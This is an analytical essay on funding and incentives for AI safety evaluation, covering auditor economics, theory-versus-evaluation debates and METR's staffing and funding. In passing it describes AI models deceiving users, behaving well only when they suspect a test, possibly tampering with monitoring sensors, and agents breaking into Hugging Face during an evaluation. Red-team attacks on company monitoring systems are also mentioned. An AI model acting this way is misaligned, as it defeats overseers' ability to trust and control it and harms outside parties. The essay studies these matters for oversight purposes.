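A larger bounty does not solve this. With a bounty of 2 units, a rigorous auditor would profit by 0.2 while companies were always unsafe. Companies would then learn to be safe under rigorous auditors, so the auditors would stop earning bounties and become lax again. This is why Bova warns that bounties can prevent a sustainable market for auditing from forming. In the simulations, bounties had almost no effect on how auditors or companies behaved. Paying a fifth of the budget as bounties was enough to ruin a scheme that otherwise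 used vigilant incentives, although paying a tenth did little damage.

The vigilant incentive pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour even when they catch nobody. It makes rigour more profitable when companies adapt to their auditors, provided the payment is larger than the 1 unit that rigour costs. The improvement is incomplete because lax auditors can keep the payment without doing any work if companies drift into being safe all the time. More auditors then become lax, and some companies start cutting corners again.

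Bova's warning does not apply to the bug bounties that technology companies already offer to outsiders who find security flaws. A company pays these bounties voluntarily and nobody punishes it for what the outsiders find, so it has less reason to change its behaviour to avoid being caught.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The model depends heavily on the assumption that rigorous auditing is less profitable than lax auditing. Bova thinks this is likely because technical audits need expensive tools and people, and because companies would probably pay more to auditors they expected to be lenient. The paper does not measure the difference in profit, and the empirical evidence on whether payment biases auditors comes from other fields. If rigorous auditors earned as much as lax ones, perhaps because companies wanted the prestige of a demanding auditor, rigorous auditing would be common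 without special incentives. If the difference were larger than the government's payment, vigilant incentives would fail too.

Bova also assumes that companies can recognise a rigorous auditor and the government cannot. This is plausible, because companies deal with their auditors directly and would notice hard questions. But the case against bounties depends on this assumption, because if companies often misjudged their auditors, some companies would be caught behaving unsafely and rigorous auditors might continue to earn bounties.

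Vigilant incentives work only if the government can later find out what an auditor missed. This might be practical for a customer-service system that makes frequent, visible mistakes. It would be much harder for a rare catastrophe, since many years could pass before anyone learned that an auditor had been negligent. Bova accepts that governments would have to monitor AI companies independently for the scheme to work, so governments that paid private auditors would still have to pay to build their own expertise.

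When Bova reduced the number of companies in the model from 50 to 10, the incentives did less to encourage rigorous auditing where it was needed. Ten is closer to the case that worries safety evaluators most, because only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems. The model leaves out collusion between companies and auditors, which may be easier when there are few of them.

Even a scheme that worked as intended could do more harm than good. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that caused it, and society is better off without precautions if the risk is low and they cause long delays. Bova gives an illustrative example for large language models, with a risk of disaster centred on 50% and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping precautions. Under those conditions, auditing would mainly slow down useful development. Auditing becomes much more worthwhile if disasters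 also harm outsiders, and that harm equals about 20% of the benefit to society of having new AI capabilities early. The case for subsidising auditors depends on the size of this harm to outsiders, which the model takes as an input.

The model addresses how to get good audits once somebody has decided to pay for them. It assumes audits are compulsory, so it cannot be used to estimate how many companies would buy them voluntarily.

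### What customers already pay for

Many organisations do pay for some kinds of testing. The UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance goods and services in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in revenue between them. Only 84 of them specialised in AI assurance. The report describes both supply and demand as below their potential, but a market of this size is hard to reconcile with the claim that no one has a reason to pay.

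The public-good argument is weaker for tests that mainly benefit the buyer. If a hospital hires someone to check a transcription tool with its own doctors, accents and background noise, the result is worth a lot to the hospital and much less to anyone else, so the hospital has a good reason to pay. Developers also gain from finding faults that would otherwise annoy customers or lead to an expensive incident. The argument applies much better to an audit of the model underneath the tool, because thousands of other products may depend on the same model.

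The evidence on buyers broadly fits this pattern. A report from Imperial College London on defence and security found that buyers want assurance because they need AI that works, fear errors with serious consequences, must comply with policies, and want to check suppliers' claims. They hire outsiders partly because they lack the skills to do it themselves. They are held back by confusion about what is on offer, difficulty sharing information, a shortage of funds and slow purchasing. These buyers would suffer directly from a bad product, so they have much stronger reasons to pay than a developer whose product might harm strangers.

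Demand for evaluation also depends on when it happens. Assurance providers told Pratt and his colleagues that most of their work is testing systems before deployment, and that customers request monitoring after deployment least of all their services. A buyer can use a test result to choose between two products, while monitoring may only show that a system the buyer has already paid for needs expensive repairs.

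The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) notes that regulation has partly driven the use of AI assurance so far, including New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act. So not all of the £1.01 billion is evidence of what customers would buy voluntarily. The evidence about investors is thinner. Brundage and colleagues report that investors are increasingly interested in AI-related risks, but investors can be interested in a risk without paying anyone to test for it, and those who fund a testing firm may be hoping for commercial sales.

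Some organisations also cannot afford tests, even when they would get most of the benefit themselves. Partnership on AI and Resaro observe that large organisations can afford assessments tailored to their own use of a system, while smaller ones usually cannot. Several small organisations using the same product could share the parts of a test that apply to all of them, but someone would have to organise this, and each would again be tempted to let the others pay.

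Independent assessments of general-purpose models benefit the most people, but it is least clear who would pay for them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that demand for these assessments is growing but that they have no suitable source of funds. Charitable donors have provided some of the money, but evaluators cannot predict how long that support will last.

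## The view that evaluation is overvalued and theory neglected

Some safety researchers think evaluation already gets more attention than it deserves. They mainly want to know how people could stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and they doubt that testing today's models helps much with that. Other critics, less interested in theory, object that evaluators examine AI companies' products but have no power to stop their release.

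Some of these critics say that evaluation gets too much money and talent compared with theory, others that it does little good unless somebody has to act on the results, and others that it does harm. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a campaigner for a ban on advanced AI may think evaluation is useless but have no enthusiasm for theory.

### Why researchers may avoid the hardest problems

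John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) is the best-known argument that safety researchers neglect the hard problems. Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He uses the image to criticize researchers who choose problems because they are easy. LeCun had earlier used it to criticize people who insisted on theory first.

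He uses two imaginary newcomers to explain how this could happen. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. Bob spends the same time on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. Alice learns why her problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

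The story doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Funders can't easily tell whether Bob's work makes a catastrophe less likely, but they can see that he is producing something. If they fund hundreds of researchers on that basis, most of those who remain will be working on tractable problems. Wentworth acknowledges that this would happen whether or not the tractable problems were the important ones, so we can't conclude from the story alone that researchers have chosen badly.

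Wentworth also thinks individuals avoid hard problems without noticing. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that a capable AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so that no one would learn that something had gone wrong. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, has no idea where to start, and goes back to something easier. She tells herself that the easier work is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. He thinks AI companies have their own reasons to avoid bad news, and that an executive who hears from two safety experts will tend to adopt the views of the one whose theory lets the company keep racing.

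Wentworth's account resembles the argument about academic careers, although different people lose out. Someone who repairs an old benchmark and someone who spends three years failing to solve a conceptual problem both have little to show a funder. If rewards go to visible new results, both theory and the maintenance of evaluations could be underfunded.

In the essay, Wentworth writes much less about evaluation itself. Bob works on a method for supervising AI, not on a test, and Wentworth says explicitly that people other than theorists also make headway on hard problems. In the discussion of his essay, he said that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might plausibly be on track to solve the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as he expects. One commenter listed evaluation and red-teaming among the routine jobs that a physicist entering the field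 might drift into. But many evaluations are slow and expensive to build, and their results are hard to publish, so the mechanism Wentworth describes would favour quick benchmark papers more than evaluation in general.

### Whether theory would do better

Replying to Wentworth, Leo Gao agreed that much practical alignment work avoids the main problem, but accused him of comparing the field with an impossible ideal. Gao said that many established researchers in language technology had insisted neural networks were learning superficial patterns and making no progress towards real understanding, a position that became harder to defend as the networks improved. He argued that most work in any field is poor, and that some work that looks shallow turns out to be a step towards the goal.

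Wentworth answered that the amount of poor work bothered him less than poor work being the most popular. He proposed asking whether a result would still be useful once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and many other things had changed. Gao replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI generally. He said many academics had disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone had noticed at first when an OpenAI paper showed that language models improve predictably with size. He and Wentworth could therefore still disagree about which work gets too much attention, even if both think attention is often misplaced.

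Other critics think theory is the less promising of the two. One called theoretical work on idealised agents a castle in the clouds, and said the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Early theorists sometimes assumed that an AI system had unlimited computing power, or that a clean boundary separated its thinking from the outside world. Defenders responded that mathematicians and computer scientists routinely study such limiting cases, and that theorists had tried harder than machine-learning researchers to drop the assumption of a clean boundary.

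A more practical objection is that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano published 27 points of disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, and the lists of core problems that Wentworth recommends also differ. If most of these lists are wrong, a researcher who stubbornly sticks to one may spend years on an irrelevant problem. The critic who made this point guessed that such stubbornness had historically harmed alignment research about as much as the attraction of easy problems. Experiments are one way to discover such a mistake, and theorists often lack an equivalent.

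Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, because they can borrow mathematical tools from other subjects. He blames the present situation largely on university clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, because they brought in ordinary science undergraduates. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, replied that this was not true of MATS, at least. Only about 20% of its participants in roughly the previous four rounds were undergraduates, and student groups ranked sixth among its main sources of applicants. Another commenter asked whether anyone had checked that physicists do make progress on these problems. Wentworth's evidence is mostly his own experience, including at a theory conference called ILIAD. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel,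 who helped organise the conference, accused him of dismissing work he had not followed closely.

Two later reviewers of the essay also disagreed. One thought much of what Wentworth criticised was a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. The other found his explanation of why researchers avoid hard problems insightful, but thought some of the best work comes from curiosity rather than from attacking the central problem directly.

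Participants agreed more about grants. A junior researcher said that short grants had made visible progress necessary, and that he had kept producing papers for longer than he should have. The commenter from MATS, who had defended the programme, also wanted some of its researchers to have a year or two of unconditional funding instead of applying for six-month grants. But funders would still need a way to distinguish a researcher who is working patiently on a hard problem from one who is making no progress. That is easier in evaluation, where funders can at least inspect a completed test.

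A review of theoretical and experimental projects from, say, 2018 could check which results later researchers used and what they cost. This would be better evidence of whether the balance between theory and evaluation is wrong than a count of theorists and evaluators, which would not settle the question. Funders could also offer long grants to a random half of a group of equally promising applicants, and see whether the recipients took on harder problems and made progress on them.

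A comparison of evaluation and theory should include what theorists would have done with more money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was for years the main centre of theoretical alignment work. Commenters on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on alignment research, disagreed about whether a larger grant to MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt by a small team to build a self-improving AI. Donors who wanted more theory might not have wanted to fund such an attempt.

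Recent experience is somewhat more favourable to experimental work than Wentworth was. *Have we already lost?* (2026) observes that improvised, experimental approaches to alignment have worked for longer than some people expected. It also says that many evaluation results plausibly still hold outside the test, even though models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. But Wentworth is concerned with systems much more capable than today's, and success with current models is only indirect evidence about those.

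### Results that nobody has to act on

Even an excellent test prevents harm only if it leads someone to delay a release, add a safeguard or change a law. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) think evaluations fail to prompt such action. They cite Apollo Research, a testing organisation that published an account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require outside audits and a response to worrying results. The campaigners objected that no such regulations existed, and that they knew of no model that a company had been forced to block, delay or restrict because of an outside evaluation.

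Barnes told an interviewer from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she would not describe METR's early work as meaningful oversight, partly because METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no formal permission to alert anyone to a worrying result.

Still, evaluation can have some effect without legal force. Brundage and colleagues credit British and American government testers with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These examples show that developers sometimes act voluntarily. They don't show how often developers ignore a finding, or whether they would act on one that required an expensive delay. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws on advanced AI, although a duty to test or report is weaker than a duty to hold back a model that fails.

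People who defend evaluation also say that the campaigners have the order backwards. Legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. If competent evaluators already exist, a law can require companies to work with them, and its drafters don't have to invent the tests or wait years for someone to train the testers. One defender compared this with American drug regulation. Companies once sold medicines with few restrictions, but by 1962 they had to prove that a new drug was safe and effective. Public outrage over a disaster helped bring about that change, but officials could also build on earlier laws.

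This answer is plausible, but it credits evaluators with laws that may never pass. It would be more convincing if legislators testified that they supported a requirement because evaluators had shown it was practical. The campaigners would have a better case if legislators repeatedly cited voluntary testing as a reason not to pass anything stronger. The campaigners also have an interest in how this question is settled, because they tend to recommend that donors fund political campaigns instead, sometimes including their own.

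Some evaluation results would be hard to use even if a law required action. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, supports evaluation as a basis for policy but thinks people can interpret many findings in opposite ways. If a model deceives its users after researchers give it a strong reason to, people who already feared deception will conclude that the model is dangerous, while sceptics will say that the researchers induced the behaviour. Both have a point, since the researchers did prompt the deception but ordinary users also give models strange instructions. Legislators deciding how much deception should prevent a release would therefore get contradictory advice about the same experiment.

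Leicht would like evaluators to measure more often how likely a model is to misbehave without encouragement. For misuse, he wants them to estimate how much harm a model's help would add in practice. He accepts that this may not suit their technical plans. He also thinks each evaluation should lead to a recommendation, from the evaluator or someone else, ranging from "don't release this at all" to a release without limits. People could later check whether a warning had been justified.

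### How evaluation could make things worse

The campaigners' more serious charge is that evaluation helps companies avoid their responsibilities. They think a company whose research might kill everyone should have to prove that it won't. An evaluator instead tests one model at a time for evidence of danger while the company continues its research. The UK AI Security Institute says its tests are not comprehensive and do not certify any system as safe, but a politician may still find it reassuring when a test finds no evidence of danger.

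Companies in most countries may develop a product unless a law stops them, so evaluators did not create this arrangement. If evaluation were abolished, companies would be just as free to develop products, and the public would know less about them. The criticism is more convincing if evaluation makes new laws less likely, either by occupying people who would otherwise have campaigned for them or by making evaluators unwilling to offend the companies.

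Evaluators need access to models and often hire people from AI companies, so they might side with the companies against strict rules. Critics have mainly supported this claim with job histories, friendships and private accounts from staff who feared losing access if they spoke out. These are reasons to watch for bias, but they don't show that bias has changed a finding or a position. Better evidence would be an evaluator that softened a report after a company objected, or that gained access and then opposed a rule it had supported.

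Leicht worries more about political credibility. Some of the donors who pay for evaluations also fund groups that lobby for evaluation requirements, which opponents can easily criticise. Publicity is another problem, because a headline saying that a model "could" deceive people is almost as effective when the model does it in 1% of tests as in 50%. Developers can also benefit from alarming results, which suggest that their product is powerful. Evaluators therefore have reasons to favour dramatic demonstrations of ability over careful measurements of how often a model misbehaves.

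If companies keep releasing models after such warnings and nothing terrible happens, officials may learn to ignore evaluators, so more evaluation could do harm even if every result were correct. Leicht's example is o1, then a new OpenAI model. OpenAI released it despite evaluators' concerns, and opponents of regulation could later point out that it had done no great damage. Leicht thinks evaluators should object loudly to a release if the model is dangerous now, and otherwise say clearly that the result is only a sign of where the technology is heading. He considers "a sign of where the technology is heading" the more accurate description for the models of that time.

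Researchers should be able to test this by showing officials different numbers of earlier warnings, some followed by harm and some not, and then asking them all to respond to the same new warning. Leicht predicts how people will react but doesn't offer data of that kind.

### How companies respond to safety work

Solving a safety problem can also bring a dangerous release forward. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until the problem is solved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may release a system without solving them.

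A company's leaders might know that their new model gives criminals useful advice, but not that it behaves well only when it suspects a test. If researchers fixed the first fault in three months instead of nine, the company would release the model six months earlier, leaving six months less to find the second fault. Dai concludes that work on legible problems, meaning those that leaders already recognize, may have little value or even do harm. He thinks making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

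Dai's argument counts against tests that help a company finish solving a familiar problem, but it supports tests that reveal unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who demonstrated the second fault to the company's leaders would be making an illegible problem legible, which is the work Dai most wants people to do.

The argument also assumes that leaders will wait for a solution once they understand a problem. A commenter on Dai's essay doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders go ahead despite obvious faults, fixing those faults will not speed up a release much, and revealing hidden ones will not delay it much. Christiano's earlier defence of practical alignment work suggests another reply, that researchers may need to solve the visible problems first to learn how to solve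 the obscure ones.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives an example of safety work that may have sped up AI development. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web, attracted safety-minded researchers partly because being able to look things up might make a model more honest. According to Ngo, it was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. He thinks people can nearly always imagine a future in which their project makes the world safer, so such justifications are worth little without outside criticism. He does not claim to be confident that faster progress has been bad overall. The projects he describes were mostly ways of building better models, so they are a warning about how safety researchers justify their work but are not evidence about the effects of testing.

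Some benchmarks blur that distinction. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after doing only the work it would have done anyway to improve its product. The study covers models and tests from 2024 or earlier, so it cannot show how common the problem is among evaluations in use today.

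In 2026 some safety advocates argued more broadly that charitable funding can replace safety spending that companies would have done anyway. In their model, a company spends money on safety until another dollar would earn it more if spent on making its AI more capable. A company might, for example, plan to spend $10 million on testing to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits. If a charity does $3 million of that work for free, the company can cut its own spending to $7 million, and the charity has mostly subsidised the development of more capable AI.

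This argument applies least to tests that companies have no commercial reason to buy, such as those for harm to people who are not their customers, so it is compatible with the argument that such tests are underfunded. A donor who believed both arguments would fund checks for rare harms to non-customers rather than checks that make a product more reliable.

The second part of the model also covers governments and the public. Visible accidents make people worry and demand more safety work. If that work prevents further accidents, the worry fades and so does the effort. Preventing small, visible failures might therefore achieve little in the long run, and might even remove the warnings that would have led to a treaty or a strict law.

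The advocates' main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company the previous month during a cybersecurity evaluation. The advocates think the incident made companies much more willing to spend on safety. It also shows that a badly contained test can do harm, though that is a stronger reason to isolate tests properly than to run fewer of them.

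In this model, evaluation can raise concern by showing that an AI system is dangerous, but finding a fault early may also let the company fix it quietly before it causes a public incident. The advocates think evaluations for hidden misbehaviour seem mostly useful once AI systems could take over if there were no safeguards, because by then nobody could count on surviving a larger warning incident. They admit that real responses to accidents are delayed and uneven. If small accidents don't reliably lead to better laws, allowing them to happen means accepting certain harm for a speculative benefit.

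These advocates recommend giving more to political campaigns and to research on verifying treaties. Companies could respond to campaigns too, by spending more on lobbying, but the advocates expect that this would at least cost the companies money and would not cancel the campaigns' effect. To find out whether donated testing replaces companies' own testing, researchers would need to know what developers spent on each kind of test before and after outsiders offered to do it.

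## How much money and how many people evaluation gets

Estimates of how many people evaluate AI differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they count different jobs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside scrutiny of the most advanced AI systems. The UK government had earlier counted 12,572 employees at AI assurance firms in the UK alone, but it included any firm that sells checks on AI products.

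The first number matters more for the dispute about safety, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a total to compare it with. It lists the organisations known to work on AI safety and estimates their staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. It estimates that about 600 people worked in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Readers pointed out organisations missing from the list, so the true totals are probably higher.

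Perhaps a few hundred people evaluate advanced AI, and 1,100 work in AI safety. The two counts overlap only partly, since a consultant who audits AI companies might appear in one and not the other. Evaluators therefore may not make up a quarter of the safety field, a share that would hardly be neglect. The growth figures don't show whether evaluation is neglected either. Technical research doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold, but evaluation belongs to both groups because some evaluators run experiments and others check whether companies follow their own policies.

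### Staff at the main organisations

METR has the best-documented staff numbers of any outside evaluator. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that it had 20 employees in March 2024, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described a 30-person non-profit in April 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* repeats a figure of about 35 from that summer. By October, CNBC (2026) was reporting fewer than 50 full-time staff. In November, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. Several of the world's largest AI companies rely on METR for outside testing, but its staff is still small after roughly doubling in two and a half years.

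METR's workload has grown too. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. If all six worked there full time, they would take up about a quarter of the technical staff METR lists. METR has also agreed to assess OpenAI, as have Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's share of this pilot assessment will occupy a team of six for four months, which is equivalent to two years of one person's work.

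The staff and budgets of government testers are hard to add to everyone else's. The grant-making charity Founders Pledge says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office have the authority to test advanced models but lack the means to test for the right risks or compare results. It says they have to subcontract or rely on outside experts even to carry out their basic mandates, so counting only their own employees would miss some of the people who do their work. Adding their budgets to those of non-profits would count some money twice, because the UK institute helps fund METR and the AI Office pays METR for technical help.

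### METR's $71 million

On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. The announcement, in METR's *Updates*, lists uses for the money, including studies of what AI can do unaided, tests of the systems companies use to monitor their models, and investigations of incidents. CNBC compares the sum with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the US tax authorities for 2024, though commitments raised over six months and contributions reported for a year are different measures.

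| Amount | What it is | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.6 million | Contributions to METR | 2024 | CNBC |
| About $15 million | What METR said its three main programmes could use | 2026 | METR |
| About $71 million | Donors' commitments to METR | Six months to August 2026 | METR |
| $40 million | Investment in Vals AI, a commercial evaluator | Announced August 2026 | CNBC |

The $71 million is more than five times the 2024 figure, but METR's income may not have grown nearly as fast, because donors may pay their commitments over several years or only if METR meets certain conditions. If they pay over three years, METR will receive about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times what it received in 2024. Over five years it would receive $14 million a year, which is hardly any increase, though it would presumably raise other money in the meantime. Doubling the six-month total to get an annual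 rate of $142 million would be even more misleading, since donors who have just made a large commitment may not make another for some time.

A single earlier year is also an unreliable basis for comparison. In October 2024 METR announced support through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and described it as its first funding on an institutional scale. The $13.6 million may include part of that gift, which would make 2024 already an unusually good year.

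METR's earlier request is a better guide to whether it is short of money. In late 2025 it told donors that each of its three main programmes could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The later commitments are nearly five times that, and would exceed it every year even if donors spread them over three years. METR's plans may have grown since then, because the August list of uses also includes investigations of incidents, which were not among the programmes it described in 2025. Still, few organisations that describe themselves as underfunded have been promised so much more than they last requested.

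METR also has resources that these sums leave out. It takes no money from AI companies, but says they give it a significant number of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. An academic group without such an arrangement would have to pay to run the same tests.

Commercial evaluators have also raised large sums. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026. It raised $40 million in one funding round, more than half of what METR raised in six months. Neither sum is a year's income, and Vals AI's investors hope for a return, while METR's donors expect none. Investors evidently believe somebody will pay to know which model is best at a particular job. They may be much less interested in tests for dangers to people who aren't customers.

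AI companies also fund evaluation. CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test Anthropic's safeguards from inside the company. METR and other non-profits plan to fund similar work there themselves. A total based on donations would count the non-profits' work but not Faculty's, even if the two were much the same.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 brought in the money

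METR's donors were probably not responding mainly to the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's six months of fundraising began in mid-February, about five months before the attack. METR's announcement does not give the date of each commitment, and some donors may have decided in the last few weeks. But METR's Beth Barnes told Business Insider that summer that METR had already been able to raise the money it needed. The reporter had visited METR's office on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack.

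Business Standard says that METR "has since secured" the $71 million, which misleadingly suggests that the money came after Barnes's interview. Most of the fundraising period was already over by the time of the interview.

Other donors were active before the attack. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen the bodies that test AI, and some of the grants were for independent evaluation. METR was also becoming famous. In April The Indian Express described AI researchers and Wall Street investors as obsessed with METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The rapid progress on that chart, and the attention it received, probably helped METR's spring fundraising more than any incident did.

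NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators after a series of cases in which AI systems acted improperly or unexpectedly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Most of the largest American AI companies then signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

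The companies were also under other pressures. Amodei's promise, for example, followed the departure of researchers who had voiced concerns about the dangers of the technology. The incidents probably increased demand for evaluators' time more than they increased funding, and METR had fewer than 50 staff to meet that demand.

### Whether the shortage is of money or people

Barnes thinks a shortage of people is now the main constraint. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider interview, she said METR would ideally be many times its present size and could raise the funds, but there were too few suitable people to hire. METR was then advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

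METR was already offering those salaries before the attack. Its advertisement from earlier in the year, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered base pay of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional researchers. At the midpoint, $350,000, the $71 million would cover the base pay of 25 technical staff for about eight years. METR also has to pay for benefits, offices, computing and the contractors who build tasks and attempt them for comparison. Even if these doubled the cost of each researcher, the money would last about four years at METR's present size, which supports Barnes's claim, at least for METR.

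Economists are often suspicious when employers complain of a shortage of workers, because employers can usually find more by paying more. METR could presumably attract some people from AI companies with salaries of $1 million. But unlike those companies, it cannot offer shares, and some of the people it wants may prefer building AI to testing it. Higher pay would also do little to increase the number of experienced evaluators in the next year or two. Donors could pay to train more, but this would take time to help, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the field has to grow quickly without lowering its standards.

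The benefit of hiring someone also depends on what that person would otherwise have done. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* notes that METR's staff include former engineers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including one who recently left Anthropic. Suppose a researcher would find seven serious faults a year on a company's internal testing team and ten at METR. If METR hires her, the total number of faults found rises by three, not ten, unless the company replaces her with someone equally good. If she had instead been making models more capable, all ten would be a gain, and some people would count the slower progress as a further benefit. Moving her might be worthwhile even if she found no more faults, because outsiders may believe METR when they would not believe the company.

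Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, differed from Barnes in telling CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". He asked who would pay evaluators and whether an unfavourable report would cost them business. He and Barnes can both be right, because METR is well known and can operate on donations for some time, while a younger group may have neither donors nor clients. One good year of fundraising also does not provide the steady income that someone needs before leaving a secure job to start an evaluation firm.

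Vals AI nearly quadrupled its staff in a year when METR could not find the people it wanted, so Barnes's complaint about hiring may not apply to every evaluation organization. Building benchmarks for particular industries probably takes different skills from judging whether an AI company might lose control of its systems. The shortage seems to be worst for people who can make that judgment, which AI companies have just promised to let outsiders make.

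### Evaluation compared with theory

None of this shows whether evaluation gets too much or too little compared with theoretical safety work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the largest relevant study of publications. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers, about one in eight, as concerned with safety or reliability, and sorted these into eight categories. Of these papers, 795 had at least one university author, and the other 383 came from companies.

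The researchers found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before a product's release, while interest in biased outputs had declined. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with what the researchers considered high-stakes issues in real use, such as persuasion, medical and financial advice, and invented facts. Companies also had far more citations per paper. Across all their generative AI research, with credit for jointly written papers divided, the five companies had 119,845 citations for 1,527 papers, or about 78 per paper. The universities had 78,858 citations for 3,578 papers, or about 22 per paper.

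Testing was one of the two areas in which companies were concentrating, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that evaluation is neglected, because Strauss and colleagues were mainly comparing research done before release with research on products in use. They call companies' laboratory work "theoretical" because it examines models in isolation, even when it consists of experiments. Someone who shares Wentworth's concerns would call much of the same research applied. The results suggest that one kind of evaluation, the study of products in everyday use, gets little attention, but they don't show whether proofs and formal models get even less.

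The sample also leaves out a good deal of evaluation. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which contain many of the companies' test results. They also did not collect papers from METR, Apollo or government testers, or theory papers from independent institutes, unless someone at one of the 11 institutions was a co-author. Even a complete sample would be a poor measure of spending, because a short proof and a year of expensive experiments each count as one paper.

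In *Expert Survey* (May 2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 experts which research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. The experts rated 105 research areas for importance and for tractability, meaning how likely further work was to make progress. Some of the areas they rated most promising were tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, deception, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Others were oversight of AI agents and the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow.

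The experts' ratings are evidence against the view that evaluation is a distraction, but they don't by themselves show that it should get more money. An area can be important and tractable yet already have as many people as it can use. If 200 researchers are testing whether models can hack and three are studying how abilities emerge, one more researcher may well achieve more in the second area. The survey also predates the money and attention of 2026, much of which went to the work its respondents had rated highly.

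Irregular's later ranking, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, came closer to measuring value for money because it separates the most important priorities from the most cost-effective ones. The most cost-effective were basic: shared resources, assessment protocols, and agreed ways of responding to incidents. Many of the most important were also among the hardest to carry out, and needed either long technical research or cooperation between governments and AI companies. Irregular sells security evaluations, so it would benefit from more spending on security, but it would not obviously benefit from shared tools that its competitors could also use.

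If this ranking is right, donors could do more by improving evaluation methods than by paying for more tests like the current ones. Evaluators interviewed by NPR had similar worries. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results became less reliable as evaluators moved from single models to groups of agents. Better methods would need statistics and clearer concepts, so some of the extra funding might go to theorists.

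### Data that would settle the question

A few recent projects give some idea of what evaluators produce with little labour. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several. At a salary of $350,000 a year, the first project cost about $20,000 in pay and the second about $40,000. In a larger project, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. At the same salary, that cost about $300,000 in pay if they worked on nothing else. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence.

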